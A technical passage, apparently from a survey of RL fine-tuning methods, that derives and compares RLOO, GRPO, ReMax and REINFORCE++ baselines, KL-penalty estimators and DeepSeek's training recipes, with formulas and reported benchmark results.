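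$$\mathbb{E}[R_js_i]=\mathbb{E}[R_j]\,\mathbb{E}[s_i]=\mathbb{E}[R_j]\cdot 0=0.$$

If a policy solves a problem once in four attempts, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. For the correct response, the other three rewards average 0, so its advantage is 1. For each wrong response, the other three average 1/3, so its advantage is −1/3. The advantages in any group add up to zero. If the responses are all correct or all wrong, each advantage is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

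In code, the loss is $-\frac1G\sum_i A_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$, where $A_i=R_i-b_i$. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, which trains with this method, treats the advantages as constants, so backpropagation differentiates only the log-probabilities.

The estimate can also be written as an average over all pairs of responses:

$$\hat g=\binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(R_i-R_j)(s_i-s_j).$$

Each pair shifts probability from the response with the lower reward to the one with the higher reward, in proportion to the difference. In the example, only the three pairs that contain the correct response contribute. A group of two has only one pair, and Ahmadian and colleagues point out that the loss then has the form of a contrastive loss, which raises the log-probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one. RLOO also weights this loss by the difference in reward.

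### Including a response in its own baseline

It is simpler to subtract the mean $\bar R$ of the whole group, but this baseline contains the response's own reward and so breaks the condition for unbiasedness. The effect is harmless in most cases. Since $\bar R=\frac1G\big(R_i+(G-1)b_i\big)$,

$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i).$$

With rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the group mean is 0.25 and the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25, three quarters of the leave-one-out values. The factor is the same for every response, so the gradient becomes shorter but keeps its direction. Multiplying the learning rate by $G/(G-1)$ compensates for the difference. Han and Hu therefore regard RLOO as practically equivalent to Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

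The factor matters when groups differ in size. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fast GPU programs over several turns, with a test result after each turn. They compared attempts at the same problem turn by turn, and because some attempts ended early, later turns had fewer to compare. Subtracting the group mean multiplies the gradient by 15/16 where 16 attempts remain and by 1/2 where two remain, so training gives too little weight to turns that few attempts reach. The leave-one-out baseline avoids this.

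Liu and colleagues also argue that the group mean penalises rare successes, because a successful program raises the baseline subtracted from its own reward. This is no disadvantage when groups are the same size, because the group mean reduces the advantage of the success from 1 to 0.75 and the penalties on the failures by the same proportion.

### Efficiency and group size

The leave-one-out baseline is a noisy estimate of the prompt's expected reward. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) worked out how much this noise hurts in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They mainly analyzed a simplified GRPO that amounts to RLOO, with no division by the standard deviation, no importance ratios and no KL penalty. They noticed that the average over pairs is a U-statistic, a type of estimator statisticians have studied since the 1940s, so they could apply existing theory to it.

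They compared it with an "oracle" that uses the prompt's true expected reward as its baseline. No real program knows this number. If $V$ is the variance of the oracle's estimate from a single response, the mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate for one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g-\nabla J\rVert^2=\frac{V}{G}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{G^2}\right).$$

The first term is the oracle's error with $G$ responses. The second is the error added by estimating the baseline, and it shrinks faster as the group grows. When the length of the score is unrelated to the reward and the true gradient is small compared with the noise, the second term is about $1/(G-1)$ times the first. Estimating the baseline then adds 33% to the error with four responses, 14% with eight and less than 2% with 64.

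Zhou and colleagues checked this on 500 arithmetic questions with three versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. REINFORCE without a baseline had the largest error in every case. The group baseline came close to the oracle with eight responses and was nearly indistinguishable from it with 32.

They also proved that in large groups no baseline that depends only on the prompt gives a lower error. The proof assumes that the squared norm of the score is uncorrelated with the reward. Han and Hu's point about response length is a reason to doubt this assumption for language models. The result also doesn't cover PPO's critic, whose predictions change from token to token.

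A larger group is not always better, because a training step can afford only so many responses. With $B$ prompts and $G$ responses to each, the error depends on

$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG^2}.$$

Here $c_1$ measures how much the gradient differs between prompts, $c_2$ the noise that remains even with the oracle baseline, and $c_3$ the cost of estimating the baseline. If the total $N=BG$ is fixed, the expression becomes $\frac1N\big(c_1G+c_2+c_3/G\big)$, which is smallest at

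$$G^{*}=\sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

Larger groups improve the baseline but leave room for fewer prompts. The best group size depends on the model and the data but not on $N$. If $c_3$ is 1,024 times $c_1$, the best group size is 32, whether a step generates 1,000 responses or 100,000.

This formula minimises an upper bound on the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one, and the actual gap may behave differently. The bound also requires the gradient's squared length to be at least $2\mu$ times the gap, for some constant $\mu>0$, so the gradient must be large whenever the policy is far from optimal. Hard problems can force $\mu$ to be very small. If a two-outcome policy with one parameter, a sigmoid, succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, its gap is almost 1 but its gradient is only about 0.0001. Then $\mu$ can be no larger than $5\times10^{-9}$, which makes the bound nearly useless.

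The experiments on group size are inconclusive. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times for each group size from 4 to 128, with 1,024 responses per step. Groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint except the first, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the harder MATH dataset they trained a 7-billion-parameter model once per setting:

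| Responses per step | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8% | 74.9% | 77.5% | 76.3% | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| 2,048 | 77.0% | 76.8% | 77.0% | 77.9% | 78.2% | 76.7% |
| 4,096 | 76.9% | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 77.6% |

Accuracy goes up and down without a clear peak. The best group size moved from 64 to 128 at the largest budget, although the formula predicts no change. Zhou and colleagues suspect the limited supply of prompts caused the shift. The results are better evidence that group size makes little difference in this range than that a universal optimum exists.

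### Three premises against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that fine-tuning a pretrained language model differs from training a network from scratch in three ways, each of which makes part of PPO unnecessary.

Their first premise is that a pretrained policy concentrates its probability on a few tokens. In their fine-tuned Llama model, after the first token of a response, the most probable of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary had about 60% of the probability on average, and the top 16 had more than 90%. They inferred that large, destructive updates are unlikely, so they saw little reason to accept the bias from bootstrapping. Their experiment with $\lambda$, in which PPO earned the most reward without any bootstrapping, supports this inference.

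However, concentrating probability on a few tokens doesn't reduce the noise much by itself. A softmax function turns a network's outputs, called logits, into probabilities $p_v$, and the expected squared length of the score with respect to the logits is $1-\sum_v p_v^2$. This is almost 1 when all 32,000 tokens are equally likely, and still 0.64 when one token has 60% of the probability and the rest is spread thinly. Pretraining probably helps more through the rewards, because nearly every response is readable text that a reward model can grade. A random network would produce only gibberish and learn little from comparing its responses.

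The second premise is that the reward arrives only at the end and that no outside events occur while the policy generates a response. Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that a response can count as a single action, which leaves no partial responses for a critic to evaluate. This conclusion needs its own evidence, because an accurate critic could still identify the token where a response went wrong. A critic isn't required under this premise, but whether its benefit justifies the extra computation can only be settled by experiment.

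The third premise is that the policy changes slowly, so training stays close to on-policy. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, for every combination of dataset and model. When they turned off clipping for both the policy and the critic, the reward curves hardly changed. This is partly because they took only two gradient steps on each batch. More steps per batch, or older samples, would move the importance ratios further from 1.

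Clipping causes a different problem when the whole response is one action. Lambert notes that developers can combine the RLOO advantage with PPO's clipping, as Hugging Face did in its widely used training library. In *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), Hugging Face reported that clipping cancelled the gradient for about 3% of the data in PPO but for 20–40% in RLOO. Taking more gradient steps per batch barely changed the RLOO figure, so rapid changes in the policy were not the cause.

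Hugging Face blamed rounding errors in a 16-bit number format. The program computes each token's probability once while generating and again while training, and the two results differ slightly even with identical parameters. In one example, the ratios between the two probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.05. The importance ratio of a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so the errors accumulate. If the errors are independent, the logarithm of the ratio for a 25-token response has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so many responses have ratios outside the permitted range of 0.8 to 1.2.

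### Win rates

Ahmadian and colleagues tested their argument on two datasets. TL;DR contains Reddit posts with human-written summaries, and 93,000 pairs of summaries ranked by annotators. HH, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, has 112,000 ranked pairs of chatbot responses. The team trained Pythia-6.9B on both datasets and Llama-7B on HH only. On each dataset, all methods that needed a reward model used the same one. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' responses to new prompts with the dataset's original responses.

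Besides PPO and RLOO, they tested four other methods:

- REINFORCE with a moving average of past rewards as its baseline;
- "vanilla policy gradient", which keeps PPO's critic as a baseline for each token but does no bootstrapping;
- RAFT, which samples several responses and uses supervised learning on the best one;
- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on the annotators' ranked pairs without a reward model or new samples.

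The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response, in percent.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, 2 responses | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
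| RAFT, 4 responses | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 points on TL;DR, 15 on HH with Pythia and 32 on HH with Llama. On HH with Llama, the largest improvement came from giving up bootstrapping. Vanilla policy gradient, which still has a critic, beat PPO by 20 points. Replacing the critic with a moving average added only three more, and comparing four responses added nine. On TL;DR, the largest improvement came from comparing four responses, which added seven points. PPO, vanilla policy gradient and REINFORCE with a moving average were within about three points of one another.

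The comparison between vanilla policy gradient and the moving average is the most direct test of the second premise. A trained critic that made a separate prediction for each token did no better than one running average for all prompts. But the responses were short, averaging 39 to 47 tokens for these two methods on HH with Llama, and a critic has more opportunity to help in a chain of reasoning thousands of tokens long.

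RLOO has a better baseline and more samples per prompt than the single-response methods, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes to its lead. The comparison with RAFT is fairer because both methods generate the same number of responses. RLOO beat RAFT in all six comparisons, though by less than a point on HH with Llama and four responses.

RLOO was also more robust than RAFT when Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the rewards. RAFT trains only on the response with the highest reward, so noise that changes the ranking can replace a good response with a poor one. In RLOO, independent zero-mean noise makes the gradient estimate less precise but leaves it correct on average.

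### How well tuned PPO was

The PPO result on HH with Llama looks like the product of a training run that went wrong. The model's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses and 104.4 for DPO. The evaluation asked GPT-4 which response was more helpful, which puts a reply of about a dozen words at a disadvantage. The PPO model also had a perplexity of 40.4 on the responses that annotators had preferred, compared with 27.6 for RLOO, so it had become worse at predicting good text.

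Ahmadian and colleagues tried few settings, with two learning rates for PPO and vanilla policy gradient and three for RLOO and RAFT. PPO has more settings to tune, including the critic's. Their experiments therefore show that PPO is easy to get wrong, which is one of their complaints about it, but not how well it can perform.

Other researchers have tuned PPO more carefully. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's earlier work on TL;DR summaries and documented more than 20 details that affect the outcome. Their PPO-trained Pythia models improved steadily with size, and the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions outperformed a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* identifies three techniques that make PPO work well: normalising the advantages, training on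 large batches, and slowly updating the reference model towards the current policy. Large batches helped most, especially for writing code. Small batches are unlikely to explain the short responses on HH, because Ahmadian and colleagues used 2,048 responses per batch for Llama, four times as many as for Pythia.

Hugging Face's test comes closest to a fair comparison of RLOO and PPO on TL;DR. Its developers adapted their RLOO code from a PPO implementation that followed Huang and colleagues, and they started both methods from the same fine-tuned models and reward models. They described RLOO's win rate as competitive with PPO's. RLOO also used 50–70% less GPU memory and ran two to three times as fast. The 6.9-billion-parameter RLOO model, trained with two responses per prompt, won 78.7% of comparisons with the human-written summaries. Ahmadian and colleagues had reported 74.2% for the same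 method, model size and number of responses. These two RLOO results differ by 4.5 points, more than the 3.1 points that separated PPO from REINFORCE with a moving average in the original table, so implementation details can matter more than the choice of algorithm when differences are this small.

The results of a broader comparison agree more with those of Ahmadian and colleagues. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tested 17 algorithms on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, using TL;DR with two kinds of reward and HH with one. Each algorithm had the same compute budget to search over three values for each of three settings. The best performers were REINFORCE, GRPO, DPO, IPO (a relative of DPO), and imitation of the best of several samples, and PPO was not among them.

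That is better evidence than a single untuned run, but it has limitations. The three settings for PPO did not include $\lambda$, which made a large difference in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. The win rates came from 200 prompts per algorithm, evaluated by a judge model that Spangher and colleagues estimated to be right about 70% of the time. They acknowledged that concentrating on one algorithm might produce better results than their survey. DPO's high rank also conflicts with its last place on TL;DR in the earlier study, perhaps because they used a version that collects new preferences during training rather than using a fixed set.

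These studies support using RLOO for RLHF mainly because it is simpler than PPO and needs fewer computing resources. It remains doubtful whether RLOO also produces better models than a well-tuned PPO.

Ahmadian and colleagues used no human judges to measure win rates, and they did not examine reward over-optimisation, in which a policy's reward keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. A method that is better at maximising the reward could reach that point sooner. On HH with Pythia, RLOO had a lower win rate with four responses per prompt (43.7%) than with two (47.6%), the only case in which win rates did not follow the rewards. This may be a sign of over-optimisation, or it may be chance. Spangher and colleagues observed the problem more clearly, as some of their models earned high rewards by giving the same output repeatedly.

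### ReMax and REINFORCE++

ReMax, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, also drops the critic but uses the reward of the greedy response as its baseline, as self-critical sequence training had done for image captions. Its name combines REINFORCE with "argmax", the operation that picks the most probable token. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lists three properties of RLHF that ReMax relies on: generating another response is fast, the text changes predictably with each token, and the reward applies to the whole response.

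ReMax needs two responses per prompt, like RLOO in its smallest version, but trains on only one. Ahmadian and colleagues preferred RLOO because it trains on every response it generates. The quality of ReMax's baseline depends on how typical the greedy response is. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time and the greedy response is correct, the baseline is 1 and the average squared advantage is 0.10, close to the minimum of 0.09. If the policy solves it only 30% of the time but the greedy response is correct, the average is 0.70, compared with a minimum of 0.21. RLOO with two responses would give 0.18 in the first case and 0.42 in the second.

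REINFORCE++, which Jian Hu published in 2025, can work with a single response per prompt. It subtracts the mean of the whole training batch as its baseline, then divides by the batch's standard deviation. It keeps PPO's clipping and applies the KL penalty to each token. A batch contains far more responses than a group, so its mean varies much less, but the batch mean doesn't adjust for the difficulty of each prompt, a weakness it shares with the moving average in early captioning models. A later variant therefore subtracts the group mean first and uses the batch only to compute the standard deviation.

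## GRPO: the algorithm and the training of DeepSeek-R1

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) combines a group baseline with PPO's clipped importance ratio. It also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) introduced the method to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model at the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek then used it for the much larger reasoning models that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, and many open recipes followed.

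Shao and colleagues objected to the memory and computation that PPO's critic requires. They also argued that the critic is hard to train, because it has to make an accurate prediction at every token while the reward model usually scores only the last one. They added that comparing responses to the same question suits reward models, which are trained on such comparisons.

### One training step

A step starts with a batch of questions. For each question $x$, the program samples $G$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ from the current policy and stores the policy's token probabilities as $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. A reward model or an answer checker gives each response a reward $R_i$. The program then subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

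$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

With rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. RLOO's advantages for the same group are 1 and −1/3. The two sets differ only in scale, but the scale depends on how often the policy succeeds, so dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts relative to the others. The division also makes the units of the reward irrelevant, so a checker that returns 1 and −1 leads to the same advantages as one that returns 1 and 0. Programs usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero when all the rewards in a group are equal.

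Every token of response $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. The program then adjusts the policy to increase

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,k_{i,t}\Big)\right].$$

The expectation is over questions and over groups of responses from the old policy. $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. The importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ and the clipping range $\varepsilon$ are the same as in PPO. The last term is the KL penalty. Its strength is $\beta$, and $k_{i,t}$ estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model at that token:

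$$k_{i,t}=u_{i,t}-\log u_{i,t}-1,\qquad u_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}.$$

The formula averages first over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. A token in a 100-token response therefore has ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response, which is another source of bias.

After one or more gradient steps on this objective, the program samples new responses from the updated policy. Shao and colleagues also described an outer loop for long training runs, which periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy and trains the reward model further on the policy's recent responses, mixed with 10% of the reward model's earlier data. They ran two rounds of this loop and saw a clear improvement, most of it in the first round.

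### What remains of REINFORCE

Shao and colleagues took only one gradient step on each batch of responses. As at PPO's first step on a fresh batch, every importance ratio then equals 1, clipping does nothing, and the derivative of each ratio is the token's score. The gradient of the objective for one group is therefore

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[A_i+\beta\,(u_{i,t}-1)\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}).$$

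Without the KL penalty, this is REINFORCE with a group baseline, except that GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Shao and colleagues pointed out that several other training methods have a gradient of the same form as GRPO's and differ only in the number that multiplies each score. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers uses 1 for every token. Online rejection sampling, which trains the policy on its own correct responses, uses 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from the length weighting, online rejection sampling is REINFORCE with no baseline.

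DeepSeekMath compared these methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Online rejection sampling clearly beat a version that sampled all its responses from the initial model, and GRPO beat both. The paper attributed GRPO's lead to its graded advantages, which can be negative and so make poor responses less probable. However, GRPO used a learned reward model in this experiment, while rejection sampling checked whether answers were correct, so the baseline may not account for the whole difference.

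### The KL term

RLHF with PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. Shao and colleagues put it in the loss instead, to avoid complicating the advantage calculation. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that a penalty in the reward accumulates over the tokens and may discourage long responses. GRPO averages the penalty over the tokens.

At each token, $k$ is an unbiased estimate of the divergence from the policy to the reference model, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The mean of $u$ over tokens sampled from the policy is $\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)/\pi_\theta(v)=1$, with the sum over the vocabulary. So $u-1$ has mean zero, and $k$ has the same mean as $-\log u$. That mean is the divergence by definition. As Zhou and colleagues note, adding $u-1$ to $-\log u$ reduces the variance and ensures that the estimate is never negative.

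Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. Then $k$ is 0.095 for the first token and 0.584 for the second, and its average under the policy is 0.193, the exact divergence. The simpler estimate $-\log u$ gives 0.470 and −0.916. It has the same average but a standard deviation almost three times as large.

Training, however, uses the gradient of the penalty, and differentiating an unbiased estimate does not necessarily give an unbiased gradient. The divergence depends on $\theta$ in two ways, through the value of $k$ for each token and through how often the policy samples that token. Backpropagation through $k$ accounts only for the first. It gives $(1-u)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and since the expected score is zero, the average over the policy's samples is

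$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(1-u)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)\big]=-\sum_v\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\Vert\pi_\theta).$$

The expected gradient for each token is therefore the gradient of the reversed divergence, from the reference model to the policy. The gradient of the intended divergence would multiply the score by $-\log u$ instead of $1-u$.

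The two multipliers are nearly equal when $u$ is close to 1, which is why *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) calls GRPO's version a biased first-order approximation. They differ greatly once the policy has moved far from the reference model. If the policy makes a token 1,000 times as probable as the reference model does, the intended multiplier is 6.9 but GRPO's is 0.999, and it can never exceed 1. If the policy makes the token 1,000 times less probable, the intended multiplier is −6.9 and GRPO's is −999. GRPO's penalty is thus weak on tokens that the policy has made much more probable, while a rare sample of a token that it has made much less probable can cause a huge update.

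Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, reported that several open-source projects and papers differentiate a KL estimate in this way. Using the simpler estimate $-\log u$ as a loss adds noise but no penalty, because its gradient is the score alone, which averages to zero. They also noted that some programs ignore how the choice of one token affects the divergence at later ones. GRPO's penalty ignores this effect too, because it acts on each token separately.

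In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with RLOO, varying only the KL penalty. GRPO's version was stable despite its bias, but subtracting the simpler estimate from the reward, which gives an unbiased gradient, produced better models. For Qwen with $\beta=0.05$, the average relative gain in accuracy was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training data. For Llama, the gains were 16% in mathematics and 4% in science. With both versions, a smaller $\beta$ led to higher accuracy, and a strong penalty lowered accuracy by more than the better estimator could raise it.

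Developers have responded by weakening, correcting or removing the term. DeepSeek reduced $\beta$ from 0.04 in DeepSeekMath to 0.001 in R1. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves the penalty out. It argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway, so the constraint is unnecessary.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the term but multiplies it by the importance ratio, which restores the missing part of the gradient. At a ratio of 1, the derivative of $\rho k$ is

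$$\big[(u-\log u-1)+(1-u)\big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=-\log u\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta,$$

exactly the multiplier that the intended divergence requires at each token. DeepSeek's developers also found that in some domains, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all gave better results.

Training software now includes such corrections. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), ByteDance's verl framework can report the value of $k$ while using the gradient of $\tfrac12(\log u)^2$, which is also $-\log u$ times the score. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, found that Hugging Face's TRL library leaves the penalty off by default ($\beta = 0$) and applies DeepSeek's correction if the user turns it on.

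### DeepSeekMath's results

Shao and colleagues started from a model they had fine-tuned on worked solutions and trained it with GRPO on about 144,000 questions related to two datasets, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems). They sampled 64 responses per question, each up to 1,024 tokens, and scored them with a learned reward model, although the correct answers were known.

| Test | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
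|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| CMATH (Chinese school mathematics) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

The policy improved on CMATH even though the reinforcement-learning questions did not come from that dataset. It also improved at solving problems by writing programs, although this stage of training did not include that kind of solution. Shao and colleagues did not compare GRPO with PPO, so these results show that training without a critic can work, but not that it works better. They also found that the chance of at least one correct answer among many samples did not rise, which weakens the case that the policy gained new abilities.

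In a second version, called process supervision, a reward model scores every step of a solution. GRPO normalises each score by subtracting the mean of all step scores in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps.

Suppose one two-step solution has scores of 0.8 and 0.8, and another has 0.8 and 0.2. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so the normalised scores are 0.58 for each good step and −1.73 for the bad one. The tokens in the first solution's two steps have advantages of 1.15 and 0.58, and those in the second have −1.15 and −1.73. The faulty step receives the larger penalty, but the sound step before it also becomes less probable.

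Shao and colleagues found that process supervision did better than a single final reward on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. It gives different tokens different credit without a critic, but requires a reward model that can judge partial solutions. Because it adds up the step scores, a solution with many above-average steps accumulates a larger advantage than an equally good one with few, which may encourage the policy to split its work into more steps.

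### Training R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. To train R1-Zero, the developers applied GRPO to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning first. They suspected that human-written solutions would restrict the kinds of reasoning the policy could discover. They computed the reward with programs that checked the answer and the format, because they had found learned reward models vulnerable to reward hacking.

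Each training step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of 512 responses per step and about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 tokens afterwards, and both accuracy and response length jumped when the limit rose. Every 400 steps, the current policy replaced the reference model, so the KL penalty limited how fast the policy changed more than how far it moved from its starting point.

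DeepSeekMath made a single update per batch of responses, but R1-Zero's training split each batch of 8,192 responses into 16 smaller batches and took one gradient step on each. By the last step, the policy had been updated 15 times since it generated the responses. The importance ratios could therefore differ from 1 and clipping could take effect, although DeepSeek used an unusually wide clipping range for R1.

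The current version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from 2026, reports that R1-Zero's single-response accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7%. Responses grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and the policy began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although no one had given it examples of this for the reinforcement-learning stage. However, the pretraining data did include a lot of mathematics, code and reasoning, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

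R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For R1, the developers therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples, then ran GRPO. They fine-tuned the model again on selected responses and other data, and finished with a second stage of GRPO. A small reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took about 140,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of the pretraining total.

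### The comparison with PPO

R1-Zero had no PPO counterpart of the same size. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO with GRPO on the MATH task using a smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion of them for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda=0.95$, the default in most open-source PPO programs, but came close to GRPO's accuracy with $\lambda=1$.

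Ahmadian and colleagues had also found that PPO for chat responses worked best at $\lambda=1$. The effect of $\lambda$ is easy to see in long reasoning responses. For a token $n$ positions before the end, generalised advantage estimation multiplies the difference between the final reward and the critic's last prediction by $\lambda^n$, which is 0.006 at $\lambda=0.95$ and $n=100$. In a thousand-token solution, most updates therefore depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions, whether or not the checker accepts the answer.

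DeepSeek's developers argued that such predictions are especially difficult for long reasoning because the policy often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. A partial solution with an error may still end in a correct answer. This is a plausible explanation for the poor result at $\lambda=0.95$, but the experiment did not measure the critic's accuracy.

The comparison covers only one task and one model, and GRPO and PPO nearly tie at $\lambda=1$. It supports GRPO mainly because PPO needed more tuning and a second large model to reach about the same accuracy.

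### How critic-free recipes spread

R1 made GRPO the usual starting point for open reasoning models, but other developers found R1's results hard to reproduce. When ByteDance's team applied standard GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, the model scored 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek reported for the same base model. *DAPO* describes changes that raised the score to 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek used.

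The largest single increase, from 42% to 50%, came when the team added dynamic sampling. As training continued, the policy answered more and more questions correctly in all 16 responses. A group of responses that are all correct contributes nothing to the gradient, so each batch contained fewer useful questions and the gradient became noisier. Dynamic sampling discards groups that are all correct or all wrong and draws new questions until the batch is full. The team added its changes one at a time in a fixed order, so the eight-point gain may partly depend on the changes already in place.

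Later recipes removed more of the original algorithm. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, lists its departures from GRPO, which include averaging the loss over all tokens in the batch and not dividing advantages by the standard deviation. JetBrains' *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) makes the same two changes and uses the leave-one-out baseline. It also omits the KL penalty, as it says recent large open systems have done. The table compares four recipes with the original.

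| Recipe | Group baseline | Divides by standard deviation | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | Group mean | Yes | In the loss, β = 0.04 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Group mean | Yes | In the loss, β = 0.001 |
| *DAPO* | Group mean | Yes | None |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Group mean | No | Corrected, weak or absent in some domains |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | Leave-one-out | No | None |

The last recipe is still called GRPO, but it computes exactly the same advantages as RLOO. It differs in how it weights tokens and handles importance ratios.

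Pan traced this convergence in the code of seven open-source training frameworks. Together, the frameworks included methods from only 37 of the 1,598 papers that proposed a general reinforcement-learning method for language models between January 2025 and June 2026. Six frameworks included dynamic sampling, and six included Dr. GRPO, the variant without the standard deviation. The adopted methods were more often small changes to the existing loss, such as a different coefficient or clipping rule, than the other methods were. These figures measure what the software offers, and developers may use only part of it.

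DeepSeek still uses GRPO, but for a narrower purpose. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses it to train separate specialist models in different domains. It then replaces the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a single model generates its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. Lambert reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra and several other 2026 models also combine specialists this way.

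## How normalisation changes what GRPO optimises

GRPO normalises its updates by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and by the length of each response. Because the standard deviation varies between prompts and the length varies between responses, these divisions change what the policy learns to maximise as well as the size of its updates.

### The arcsine objective

Suppose a checker gives a correct response a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of 0, and let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a certain prompt correctly. The expected reward is then $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. The mean and standard deviation of a large group come close to the true values, so the advantages are approximately

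$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

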